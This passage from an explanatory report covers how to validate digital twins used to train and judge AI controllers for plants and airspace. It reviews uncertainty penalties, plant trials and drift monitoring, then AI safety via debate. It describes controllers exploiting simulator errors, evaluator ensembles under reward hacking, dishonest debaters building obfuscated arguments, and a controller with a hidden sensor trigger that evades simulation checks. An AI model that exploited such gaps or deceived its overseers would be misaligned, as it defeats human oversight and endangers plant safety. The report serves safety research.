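Trials with language models have so far used much smaller equipment. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, from Imperial College London, describes a laboratory device with two heaters that had to hold a target average temperature while disturbances affected the two sides unequally. A language model proposed the power for each heater, and a twin checked each proposal against fixed rules, much as in Cruzes's data-centre system. If the model ran out of retries, a cautious backup policy or a human operator took over.

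The language model performed about as well as a standard controller widely used in industry. Control got worse when the researchers removed the reject-and-retry loop, so the checks helped. They traced failures to the language model not following instructions and to its crude approximations of the heaters' equations. Success on this device is weak evidence about dangerous equipment, since an ordinary controller could already control the device.

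In a separate test, language models planned routes from a fault back to normal operation through 180 randomly generated maps of permitted steps. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, found a valid route every time within five retries. The checker had the complete map, so it could not be wrong about which steps the map permitted, whereas a twin of a physical plant can be wrong about temperatures. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* lists the need for precise digital representations as one limit of its prototypes and concludes that people still have to step in when safety is at stake.

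### The UK airspace twin

Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, built a digital twin of the airspace over England to train and test AI air traffic controllers, and have published an unusually detailed validation of it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin combines records of more than 20 million flights with a model of aircraft performance. An AI agent gives instructions such as "climb" or "turn left", and the twin simulates how the aircraft respond. Because weight, wind and pilot behaviour vary between flights, the twin produces a range of possible flight paths instead of a single one.

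One check compared simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, with real descents held back from training. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the real and simulated times to reach the bottom of the descent was 0.158. This means that the shares of real and simulated aircraft that had finished descending by any given time never differed by more than 15.8 percentage points. The average mismatch between the two distributions, by a second measure, was 31.8 seconds. Pepper and colleagues admit that such figures are hard to interpret, and regulators have not yet set thresholds for them.

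The team also tested the twin on a week of real traffic from July 2019. The twin started from each aircraft's recorded position and instructions and predicted the most likely path, which the team compared with the path the aircraft flew. They made the same comparison for BADA, the industry's standard performance model.

| Average error for descending 737-800s | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
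| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin is clearly better than the standard model, but an error of 566 feet per minute is still large for some purposes. Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically when they are close together horizontally, and an error of that size would use up the margin in under two minutes if it persisted. An agent therefore needs to be safe across the range of possible paths, not only on the most likely one.

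The team also recreated the 31 practice exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers. Trainees had already done each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. The researchers gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments and compared aircraft positions every six seconds. College instructors judged that differences of up to 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both thresholds.

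Setting the thresholds with instructors makes the test relevant to its purpose. However, the test compares one simulator with another, and the twin used a component tuned to imitate the college's simulator. The averages also cover every aircraft, moment and run in an exercise, so they could hide a large error at the moment when two aircraft were closest.

The twin counts losses of safe separation and estimates fuel use, but people judge the AI agents. Pepper and colleagues argue that automatic measures cannot capture a trained controller's situational judgement, so in January and August 2025 human assessors graded two agents much as they grade trainees. Each agent had three half-hour runs, and a separate assessor reviewed the results. An agent built from written rules was unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence in January and satisfactory in three of them by August. That is good evidence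 of progress on the course, but the agent has not controlled real aircraft.

The twin's developers do not yet claim to have shown that it is good enough for its intended uses. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) divide what they would have to show into smaller claims and identify the evidence each would need. They separate accuracy, which is how closely the twin matches recorded data, from fidelity, which is how completely and realistically it represents the airspace. The twin uses a simplified model of the busy lower airspace around London's airports and mostly excludes military flights.

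Pepper and colleagues also leave open whether regulators should assess the twin and the AI agents separately or together. The choice matters because the real flights used to validate the twin followed instructions from human controllers. An AI agent that gives unusual instructions, such as many small speed changes during a descent, could take the twin outside the conditions it was validated for, so at least part of the validation has to use the agents' own instructions.

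## Uncertainty estimates, several simulators and tests on the plant

A controller can take a digital twin into conditions where nobody has validated it. Domain randomization makes a controller less sensitive to the errors that can result, and modifier adaptation corrects the twin at the plant's current settings. Engineers can also estimate where the twin is likely to be wrong, keep the controller in familiar conditions, compare several simulators, or gather more evidence from the plant.

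### Penalties for uncertainty

The usual way to estimate a learned model's error is to train several models on the same records from different random starting points. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. Its members tend to agree where the records are plentiful and to disagree where they are sparse, so the training procedure can subtract the disagreement from the score:

$$\tilde r=\hat r-\beta u$$

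Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the disagreement and $\beta$ is a weight that the engineers choose. *MOBODY* (2025) uses this formula with seven models.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made such penalties standard. MOPO subtracts the disagreement, as described above. MOReL identifies the states where the models disagree strongly and, according to *UNIQ* (2026), applies a very large penalty to any step that enters them. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, a controller cannot score higher in the simulator than it will on the plant.

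Suppose engineers replace the second reactor's twin with an ensemble. Its average forecast is the same straight line as before, and its members agree up to 355 K. Above that, their forecasts fan out with a standard deviation of $0.02(T-355)^2$ percentage points. The real error is $0.05(T-355)^2$, so the disagreement grows in the right place but is 2.5 times too small. The optimizer's choice then depends on the weight:

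| Weight β | Temperature chosen | Yield of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 K | 70.0 |
| 0.5 | 375 K | 70.0 |
| 1 | 365 K | 81.0 |
| 2.5 | 359 K | 82.8 |
| 5 | 357 K | 82.6 |

A weight of 2.5 cancels the error exactly and leads to the plant's real optimum. Excess caution does little harm here, but too little can lose 12.8 points. The owner could find the right weight only by measuring the plant above 355 K. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the weight needs careful tuning and that a penalty may restrict exploration. Its own method also needs the real system, because it prepares policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them while training continues there.

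In practice, the size of the disagreement can be much further off. Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published simulator for the walking robot ANYmal D, in which five predictors supply a penalty of this kind. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the disagreement was good at showing which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error. But only 4.6 percent of the real values fell within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with the 68 percent expected if the disagreement had been the right size.

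A larger weight can correct a penalty that is too small by a constant factor, but in this simulator the factor grew with the length of the forecast. The disagreement was 6.6 times too small after one step, 31 times after 100 steps and 42 times after 368.

Singh traced part of the problem to the design of the five predictors, which shared 89 percent of their parameters and at every step all continued from the same averaged forecast. When each predictor continued from its own forecast instead, the share of real values within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length brought that share close to 68 percent. Large errors remained too common, since only 84 percent of values fell within two standard deviations after 100 steps, compared with 95 percent in a normal distribution. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't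 show how much the wrong scale harms a controller.

These results qualify the common view that disagreement among an ensemble's members is a reliable sign of unfamiliar conditions. *UNIQ* states this view but notes that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that estimated uncertainty usually correlates strongly with errors outside the data, but that inaccurate estimates often make the resulting policies worse.

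Penalizing disagreement doesn't help, whatever the penalty's weight, if the models all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose every model in the reactor's ensemble is a straight line fitted to exact records from below 355 K. The lines then coincide and all predict 90 percent at 375 K, so the optimizer goes there whatever the weight. Disagreement can reveal uncertainty about the models' parameters, but not a reaction that every model leaves out. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets the penalty as a defence against a whole set of models that fit the data. On that reading, the defence works only if the real plant resembles a model in the set, which here contains only one straight line.

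### Staying in the validated region

A simpler precaution is to keep the controller within the conditions in which engineers have checked the twin. They can set hard limits on temperatures and flows, or require the controller's actions to stay close to those in the records. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't require an estimate of the twin's errors.

Confining a controller to the range in which operators have run the plant rules out better strategies outside that range. With a limit of 355 K, the second reactor yields 82.0 percent, 0.8 points below its best. If its operators had never gone above 345 K, the same rule would hold it to 78.0 percent, 4.8 points below its best. The rule sacrifices the most yield at plants that people have run timidly, which are the plants where an AI controller has most to offer. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) argue in *RENEW* that penalties and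 confinement both gain robustness by giving up some of the exploration and generalization that make a learned simulator attractive.

A controller can also leave familiar conditions while every reading stays in range, for example by switching the tank between 340 and 355 K every few minutes. A new supplier's feed might contain an impurity that no sensor measures. Confinement depends on the twin ranking settings correctly inside the region, but in the vinyl acetate study by Dake and colleagues, optimizers lost over 30 percent of the profit in a range that the models' data covered.

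The owner can widen the region in small steps. At 357 K, the twin predicts 82.8 percent and the plant gives 82.6. At 359 K, the twin predicts 83.6 and the plant gives 82.8. At 361 K, the twin predicts 84.4 and the plant gives 82.6. By then the twin's error is obvious, and the steps have caused almost no loss.

This works because the reactor's losses grow gradually and aren't permanent. A runaway reaction is different because it heats the tank faster as the tank gets hotter, and above some temperature the cooling jacket can't remove the heat fast enough. A two-degree step might cross that point, and measurements just below it could look normal.

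### Averaging several simulators

A company might commission several simulators and average their forecasts. Suppose there are $k$ of them, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $k^2$:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

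Adding simulators shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. If σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.5, five simulators reduce the typical error from 2 points to 1.55. Twenty would reduce it to 1.45, and no number of simulators could reduce it below 1.41. If their errors were independent, five simulators would reduce it to 0.89.

Using several simulators also reduces the overestimate that comes from selecting the controller with the highest score. Among 100 equally good controllers, the overestimate for the top scorer averages 5.0 points with one simulator, 3.9 with the five correlated ones and 2.2 with five independent ones.

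It is tempting to read close agreement among the simulators as a sign of accuracy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can be backwards. They studied AI models that score the answers of other AI models, but the algebra applies to any set of numerical scores. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between the judges. For judges with no fixed offsets from one another, its expected variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(k-1)/k$, which falls as the correlation rises. For five simulators with σ = 2:

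| Correlation of errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.92 |

The simulators that agree best are the least accurate as a group.

They also prove that no analysis of the judges' own scores can reveal an error that all the judges share, because raising the true quality of an answer and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. If five twins all predict a yield of 90 percent at 375 K, the plant may give 90 percent, or it may give 70 percent while every twin is 20 points too high, and only evidence from outside the twins can distinguish the two cases.

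Afrin and Shihab then measured real judges. In one test, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would have, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and various combinations of five judges picked the best. The plain average of all five picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although more than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate rules, such as taking the lowest score or weighting the judges by their past errors, did not reliably do better. The panel of five still picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, and the scores of the winning answers were less inflated.

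These judges scored text, and the errors of plant simulators might be more or less correlated than theirs. Simulators built from the same records tend to omit the same things, but a physics model and a neural network are more likely to fail in different places.

A company can require every simulator to approve an action instead of averaging their results. If two simulators each approve 5 percent of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25 percent. If an omission common to both accounts for 3 of those 5 percentage points, about 3 percent will still get through. Requiring both approvals may also raise the share of safe actions rejected from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent.

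### How much a plant trial can establish

Trials on the plant avoid the twin's errors altogether, but they are slow. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of trials. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

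The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If 30 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 percent. With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is about 1 percent, and one failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6 percent.

If each trial is an eight-hour shift, 300 trials take 100 days. Showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 shift in 1,000 takes 3,000 shifts without a failure, or two years and nine months, and the controller must not change during that time. If the developers retrain it, they have to start the count again unless they can argue that the old trials still apply.

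The formula also assumes that the trials are typical of later use and independent of each other. Trials on a hundred spring days are not typical of summer use, because they include no heat waves. Thirty shifts that use feed from the same delivery are not independent if the danger comes from the feed, and are then closer to one trial than to thirty.

### Simulated runs as a supplement

Simulated runs are easy to produce, so it would help if they could supplement a small number of real ones. Pooling the two does not work, because an average of 20 real days and 10,000 simulated days would be almost entirely the twin's forecast, with nearly all of its bias.

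*Control variates*, a standard statistical method, use the twin only to adjust for luck in the choice of trial days. Suppose the plant averages a yield of 81.0 percent over 20 trial days. The twin predicts 82.5 percent for the feed and weather of those days, and 83.0 percent over 100,000 simulated days that represent the plant's usual range of conditions. These predictions imply that the trial days were half a point harder than usual, so the corrected estimate is 81.0 + 0.5 = 81.5 percent. The twin's overestimate of about 1.5 points cancels because it affects both simulated averages equally.

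In general, if $\bar R$ is the real average, $\bar S_n$ the simulated average for the same $n$ days and $\bar S$ the simulated average over all conditions, the estimate is

$$\bar R-\lambda(\bar S_n-\bar S).$$

The example used $\lambda=1$. With unlimited simulated runs and the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the real trials alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same days. At $\rho=0.9$ this factor is 0.19, so 19 real trials combined with simulation give the same precision as 100 real trials alone. At $\rho=0.5$ the factor is 0.75, so 75 real trials are needed.

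This correlation measures how well the twin predicts the days on which a single controller will do well, whereas the SRCC compares several controllers. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea during training and shows that a simulator can't remove the randomness of the real system's own response. If 19 percent of the variation in yield comes from chance events that no twin could foresee, even a perfect twin would have a correlation of only 0.9.

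Published correlations for robots are lower. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and rebuilt each object in a physics simulator. They combined 60 paired tests with hundreds of extra simulated ones. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 percent. For a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. When the team left out the hardest of four starting positions, the general-purpose policy's success varied less, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

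The savings are smaller than the formula suggests, partly because Badithela and colleagues used a stricter calculation whose error margins hold even for small samples. Ordinary control variates estimate the variance from the same few trials. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the error margins from ordinary control variates missed the true value more often than they should have, and adding simulated runs could make this worse.

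Paired trials are a strong defence against model exploitation if they take place after the developers have finished the controller. At 375 K, the correction removes the twin's entire 20-point error, even though the optimizer searched for that error.

Control variates improve the estimate of an average, which rare accidents barely affect. If neither the plant nor the twin fails in any of 20 paired trials, the failure data have no variation for the control variate to remove, so the upper limit on the failure rate remains about 3/20, or 15 percent (14 percent by the exact formula). If the twin leaves out the cause of the accidents, its forecasts won't correlate with them.

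### Collecting data where controllers strain the model

The owner can also use tests on the plant to improve the twin. A single measurement at 363 K would show a yield of 82.0 percent, where the twin forecasts 85.2. If the engineers then added a loss that grows with the square of the number of degrees above 355 K, they would recover the missing term exactly, and the optimizer would move to 359 K. The test would not reduce the yield, since the plant yields the same at 363 K as at 355 K. A thousand more measurements below 355 K would not have corrected the error, because the loss occurs only above that temperature.

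Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn this into a general method. They want the simulator $\hat M$ whose worst error over all policies is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_\pi\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the real system and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its value in the simulator. To find policies that expose large errors, the method trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the simulator's estimated prediction error as the reward at each step. The policy therefore learns to seek out states where the estimated error is large. The method then runs the policy in the real system, refits the simulator with the new data added, and repeats the process.

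The first tests of the method used five simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a hopping robot, with initial data that under-represented difficult moments like ground contact. Compared with ordinary fitting, the method cut the error in those difficult conditions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, the error in difficult conditions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all conditions rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so a validation report that gave only the average would have favoured the wrong model.

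In a second test, new policies were trained entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in simulators built with the paper's method came close to the best possible real score in all four tasks. Those trained in a simulator fitted in the usual way to data from a reward-seeking policy failed in three of the four.

"Real" here means a standard physics simulator, which each method could use for a million steps. A reactor taking one step a minute would need almost two years to run that many. The method also sends the system wherever the model is least accurate, which in a chemical plant may be where an accident is most likely. The plant's owner would have to add safety limits, and these would prevent the method from finding some of the model's errors.

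Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair a simulator without new data from the real system. Their method generates pairs of short simulated episodes, starting where an ensemble disagrees most, and collects judgments of which episode is more physically realistic. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred episode more likely. The wording of the question matters because a person asked which episode in a simulated maze was more successful might prefer the one in which the agent passed through a wall, and that preference would reinforce the exploit.

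With 1,600 such comparisons, the model's accuracy in predicting moves in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the starting points were chosen at random. The comparisons came from a program that knew the correct answer, and people would make mistakes. The method is also meant to catch only obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls, whereas an operator shown simulated yields of 90 and 70 percent at 375 K could not tell which was realistic. Because the method looks for errors where the models in the ensemble disagree, it would tend to miss errors they all share.

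### Watching for drift

Even a well-validated twin becomes inaccurate as the plant fouls, wears or receives different feed. Engineers call this *drift*. A single bad day is weak evidence of drift because a good decision can have an unlucky outcome, and changing conditions make results from different days hard to compare.

Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023), in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins*, use percentiles to compare real results with a twin's predictions. After each decision, they run the twin many times under the same conditions and record the share of simulated results that fall below the real one. If the twin is accurate, the real result is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so over many decisions the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, the plant's results are regularly lower than the twin predicts. They then use a standard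 statistical test to check whether chance could explain the pattern.

The tests were tried on a simulated city in which a digital twin advises the fire service where to move spare engines during a major incident. Changes to the traffic lights that were missing from the twin delayed some journeys by up to four minutes. The tests detected the problem within 40 decisions in 92 of 100 runs.

Small differences are much harder to detect. In another experiment, the real average differed from the twin's by about a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, and the best test detected this within 100 decisions in 63 percent of runs. When the difference was half as large, it did so in 25 percent. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson add that detection is considerably slower if the twin starts out right and the plant changes later, which is the usual case. Their tests can also flag harmless errors, such as a constant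 offset that leaves the best decision unchanged.

An operator who checks a fixed threshold every minute will eventually get a false alarm. *OpenTwin* (2026), on digital twins of mobile-phone networks, avoids this by keeping a running total of evidence against the twin. Engineers can check this total at any time without raising the overall rate of false alarms. Strong evidence triggers refitting the twin to the network.

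A refitted twin needs checking before it is used as a judge. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends keeping the old model in use until the new one has passed validation. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) applies this to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). After an alarm, the system collects 300 data points, refits an idle copy of the model, compares the two models on 50 further points, and switches to the copy only if it passes.

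A drift monitor can compare the twin with the plant only at the conditions where the plant is running. At the point where the two-step method can stall on the Williams–Otto reactor, the model reproduces the profit exactly, so a monitor that tracked profit would raise no alarm while the plant lost money. If a controller moved the second reactor to 375 K, the alarm would come immediately after the yield fell. That would be soon enough to save most of the month's production, but too late to prevent an explosion.

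### Dangers that nobody can test

The owner will not make the first reactor's cooling fail at full output to test a controller. With no trials, the 3/n rule gives no useful limit, and control variates have no real results to pair with simulated ones. The policy-aware method would need data from an actual failure. Drift detection can show that the jacket is losing capacity and the plant is moving closer to danger, but it can't check the twin's forecast of what happens after the failure.

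Uncertainty penalties and groups of simulators still produce numbers for such a condition, but nobody can check the scale of those numbers there. By Afrin and Shihab's argument, the simulators' agreement also can't rule out an error they all share. Strong disagreement is still a good reason for an owner to refuse a controller, though close agreement does little to justify accepting one.

Confinement is the most reliable approach because it doesn't depend on knowing what lies outside the validated region. It protects against dangers the controller would cause, such as running the tank too hot. But a pump can fail however carefully the controller behaves, and the plant then leaves the region.

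In that case, engineers can often test the parts of an accident separately. They can measure in a laboratory how much heat a small sample of the mixture releases, and they can stop the real pump while the tank holds only warm water. These tests provide the outside evidence that a set of simulators lacks, but engineers still need a model to combine the results into a forecast for the full-size tank.

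Engineers can also reduce how much depends on the twin's forecast. If laboratory measurements show that the reaction heats the tank by at most 3 °C a minute, a tank at 91 °C without cooling takes at least 80 seconds to reach 95 °C. An emergency system that floods the tank with cold liquid within that time does not rely on the twin, and engineers can check how fast its valve opens whenever the reactor is empty.

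## Debate with a simulation in the judge's place

A digital twin reveals a controller's weakness only if somebody simulates the conditions in which the controller fails. If 1 in 10,000 combinations of feed, coolant temperature and fault makes a reactor overheat, 1,000 random runs have less than a 10 percent chance of including one. A company could instead have a second AI system search for failures and reward it for each one it finds.

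Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, usually a person, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

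The judge in a debate doesn't have to hear every argument. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or prices, because each side uses its turn on the point most likely to win.

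In a debate about a controller, the *advocate* defends the controller and the *critic* attacks it. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training, with one debate per action for a system such as a robot. Once trained, the system can act without a debate. A plant's owner could also require each new controller to pass a debate before installation.

### Checking a long simulation in nine moves

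A program can also judge a debate. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move in the board game Go is good, but two strong programs can play the game out from that position, and the rules then determine who won. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a debater judged by the rules of the game.

They also show how two debaters can settle a dispute about a simulation too long for the judge to run. Suppose the advocate claims that the reactor's twin, run for a shift of 480 one-minute steps, ends with the tank at 88 °C, and the critic disagrees. The advocate must then state the tank's condition after 240 minutes, and the critic says which half of the shift contains the error. The advocate next states the tank's condition at the midpoint of that half, and the two repeat the process. After nine halvings, they disagree about a single minute,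 which the judge can calculate. An honest critic that has run the simulation always knows which half to choose.

This procedure establishes only what the simulator would calculate, which may differ from what the plant would do. In Go there is no such difference, because the rules define the game completely. But a digital twin that leaves out one of the plant's side reactions would still pass all nine checks.

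The procedure also fails if the simulation includes random disturbances. Suppose they raise or lower the tank's temperature by about 0.1 °C each minute, and the changes add up. A dishonest debater could claim a rise of 0.1 °C every minute for an hour. Each step would look ordinary, but the total would be 6 °C, while the net change from real disturbances would typically be less than 1 °C. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that AI systems could learn to play that version well, especially if the simulated system is chaotic. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed protocols that allow for randomness and keep the honest side's work manageable, but they had in mind simulations of AI systems, not physical plants.

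### Three arrangements for a plant

Debate and simulation can be combined in at least three ways, which differ in who decides and in what the debaters may say.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the advocate can do | What the critic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator verdict | The simulator, with a written limit | Propose a controller | Choose the scenarios in which it runs |
| Simulator evidence | A person or an AI model | Present runs and explain them | Present other runs and dispute the explanations |
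| Open challenge | A person or an AI model | Also defend the simulator | Also argue that the simulator is wrong |

Under a simulator verdict, the advocate proposes a controller $\pi$, and the critic picks a scenario $w$ from a permitted set $W$, such as a pump failure with the coolant at 20 °C. The simulator calculates the margin $m_S(\pi,w)$ between the peak temperature and the limit of 95 °C. The critic wins if the margin is negative. If both sides play perfectly, the advocate wins exactly when

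$$\exists\,\pi\ \ \forall\,w\in W:\quad m_S(\pi,w)\ge 0,$$

that is, when some controller stays within the limit in every permitted scenario. Irving and colleagues use the same formula for any debate with two moves. A single run can then stand in for all the others, but only if the critic is good at finding failures. A pass against a weak critic means little.

This kind of debate works for limits that a controller must never break. But one bad day can't refute a claim about average yield, and each side would pick the days that suited it. The owner would have to fix the mix of scenarios beforehand, which would leave the debaters little to choose.

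When the simulator only supplies evidence, the debaters can argue about what a run means. The critic might present a run in which the feed jumps from 40 to 60 litres a minute within ten seconds and the tank reaches 97 °C. The advocate might reply that the pump needs a minute to make that change, and present a run with the slower rise and a peak of 93 °C. The judge can repeat both runs to check that the debaters reported them correctly, but must still decide whether the feed could rise that fast. A person couldn't judge a debate like this every minute. Irving and colleagues suggest training an AI model to predict human decisions and letting it judge most debates, though that brings back a learned judge with its own errors.

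In an open challenge, the critic could point out that the second reactor's records stop at 355 K, so nothing supports the twin's forecast of a 90 percent yield at 375 K. The advocate could answer that the same straight line has fitted the data over a 15-degree range. Neither argument settles whether the forecast is right, but the judge now knows to measure the yield above 355 K.

Irving and colleagues built a game that suggests how to limit the number of such measurements. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If one player says a certain pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to conceding the point. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play. A plant's owner could give each debater the right to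 one laboratory or plant measurement. A critic that claimed a yield of 82 percent at 363 K, where the twin forecasts 85.2, would often win without the test, because an advocate that knew the claim was true would only lose by asking for it. The threat of a measurement works only for conditions that somebody could safely measure.

### What changes when the simulator decides

How an argument sounds can sway both people and language models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this with debates that vary the style of presentation but keep the facts and claims fixed. A physical simulator doesn't take arguments as input, so debaters can't sway its verdict by how they present their case.

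A simulator verdict also prevents the critic from using its best argument against a bad forecast. Suppose the critic has read a laboratory paper on the second reactor's side reaction. It can choose the feed, the weather and the faults, but none of these choices adds the missing reaction to the model. The twin predicts 90 percent at 375 K, and the critic loses a debate in which it was right. A human judge can be misled by arguments, but could also have been persuaded by the critic's evidence.

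"AI safety via debate", the original paper, includes an experiment with a fixed and flawed judge, a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one chosen in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. Before each move, both could try out thousands of continuations on the judge. In these debates, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

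So debate can improve the decisions of a judge that never changes, even when the dishonest side can search for the judge's weaknesses. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. An honest debater wasn't allowed to disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The critic of the second reactor is in the same position when a simulator gives the verdict, because the rules don't let it present the decisive evidence.

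The plant's case is also harder because a simulator's forecasts can be false, whereas every pixel in the experiment was a true fact about the image.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that neither side can find.

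The debater starts with a false answer and picks a related claim to support it. This claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It has to be substantial enough to support the answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends this claim with another chosen the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

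The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2 percent. Refusing to trust any long argument wouldn't solve this, because honest arguments about the same questions were long too. In two honest examples, Barnes and Christiano had around 30 claims after writing out less than half of the argument. A dishonest critic could say that those arguments must also contain an error somewhere, and to the judge this would look much the same as the honest opponent's objection.

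Letting a simulator decide the debate avoids long arguments but has a similar weakness. Suppose a controller behaves dangerously only when ten sensors show one particular combination of readings, and each sensor can show 100 values. A critic that tried a million of the 10²⁰ combinations a second would need about three million years to try them all. If the critic had good evidence that such a trigger existed, for example from the controller's training records, a human judge could reject the controller without knowing the exact combination. With a simulator as the judge, the controller would pass, because the critic couldn't specify which combination to simulate.

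### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. At each level, if the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims imply that its probability for the larger claim was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the discrepancy. At the last level, human judgement replaces the probabilities.

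Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that part the same way, the estimator's error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from a false part it can't locate.

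The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. An estimator can defeat a long argument by slightly doubting every part, so the protocol only works for arguments that survive small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each part has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

The claim that the reactor will stay below 95 °C might require a sensor, a valve and a pump all to work. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the claim could fail with a probability of up to 3 percent, so $\rho=3$. An argument that depends on 100 separate conditions has $\rho=100$. If any one of three protective systems is enough, the claim fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of at most 1 percent, so $\rho=1$. Redundant safety equipment therefore makes a plant easier to argue about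 as well as safer.
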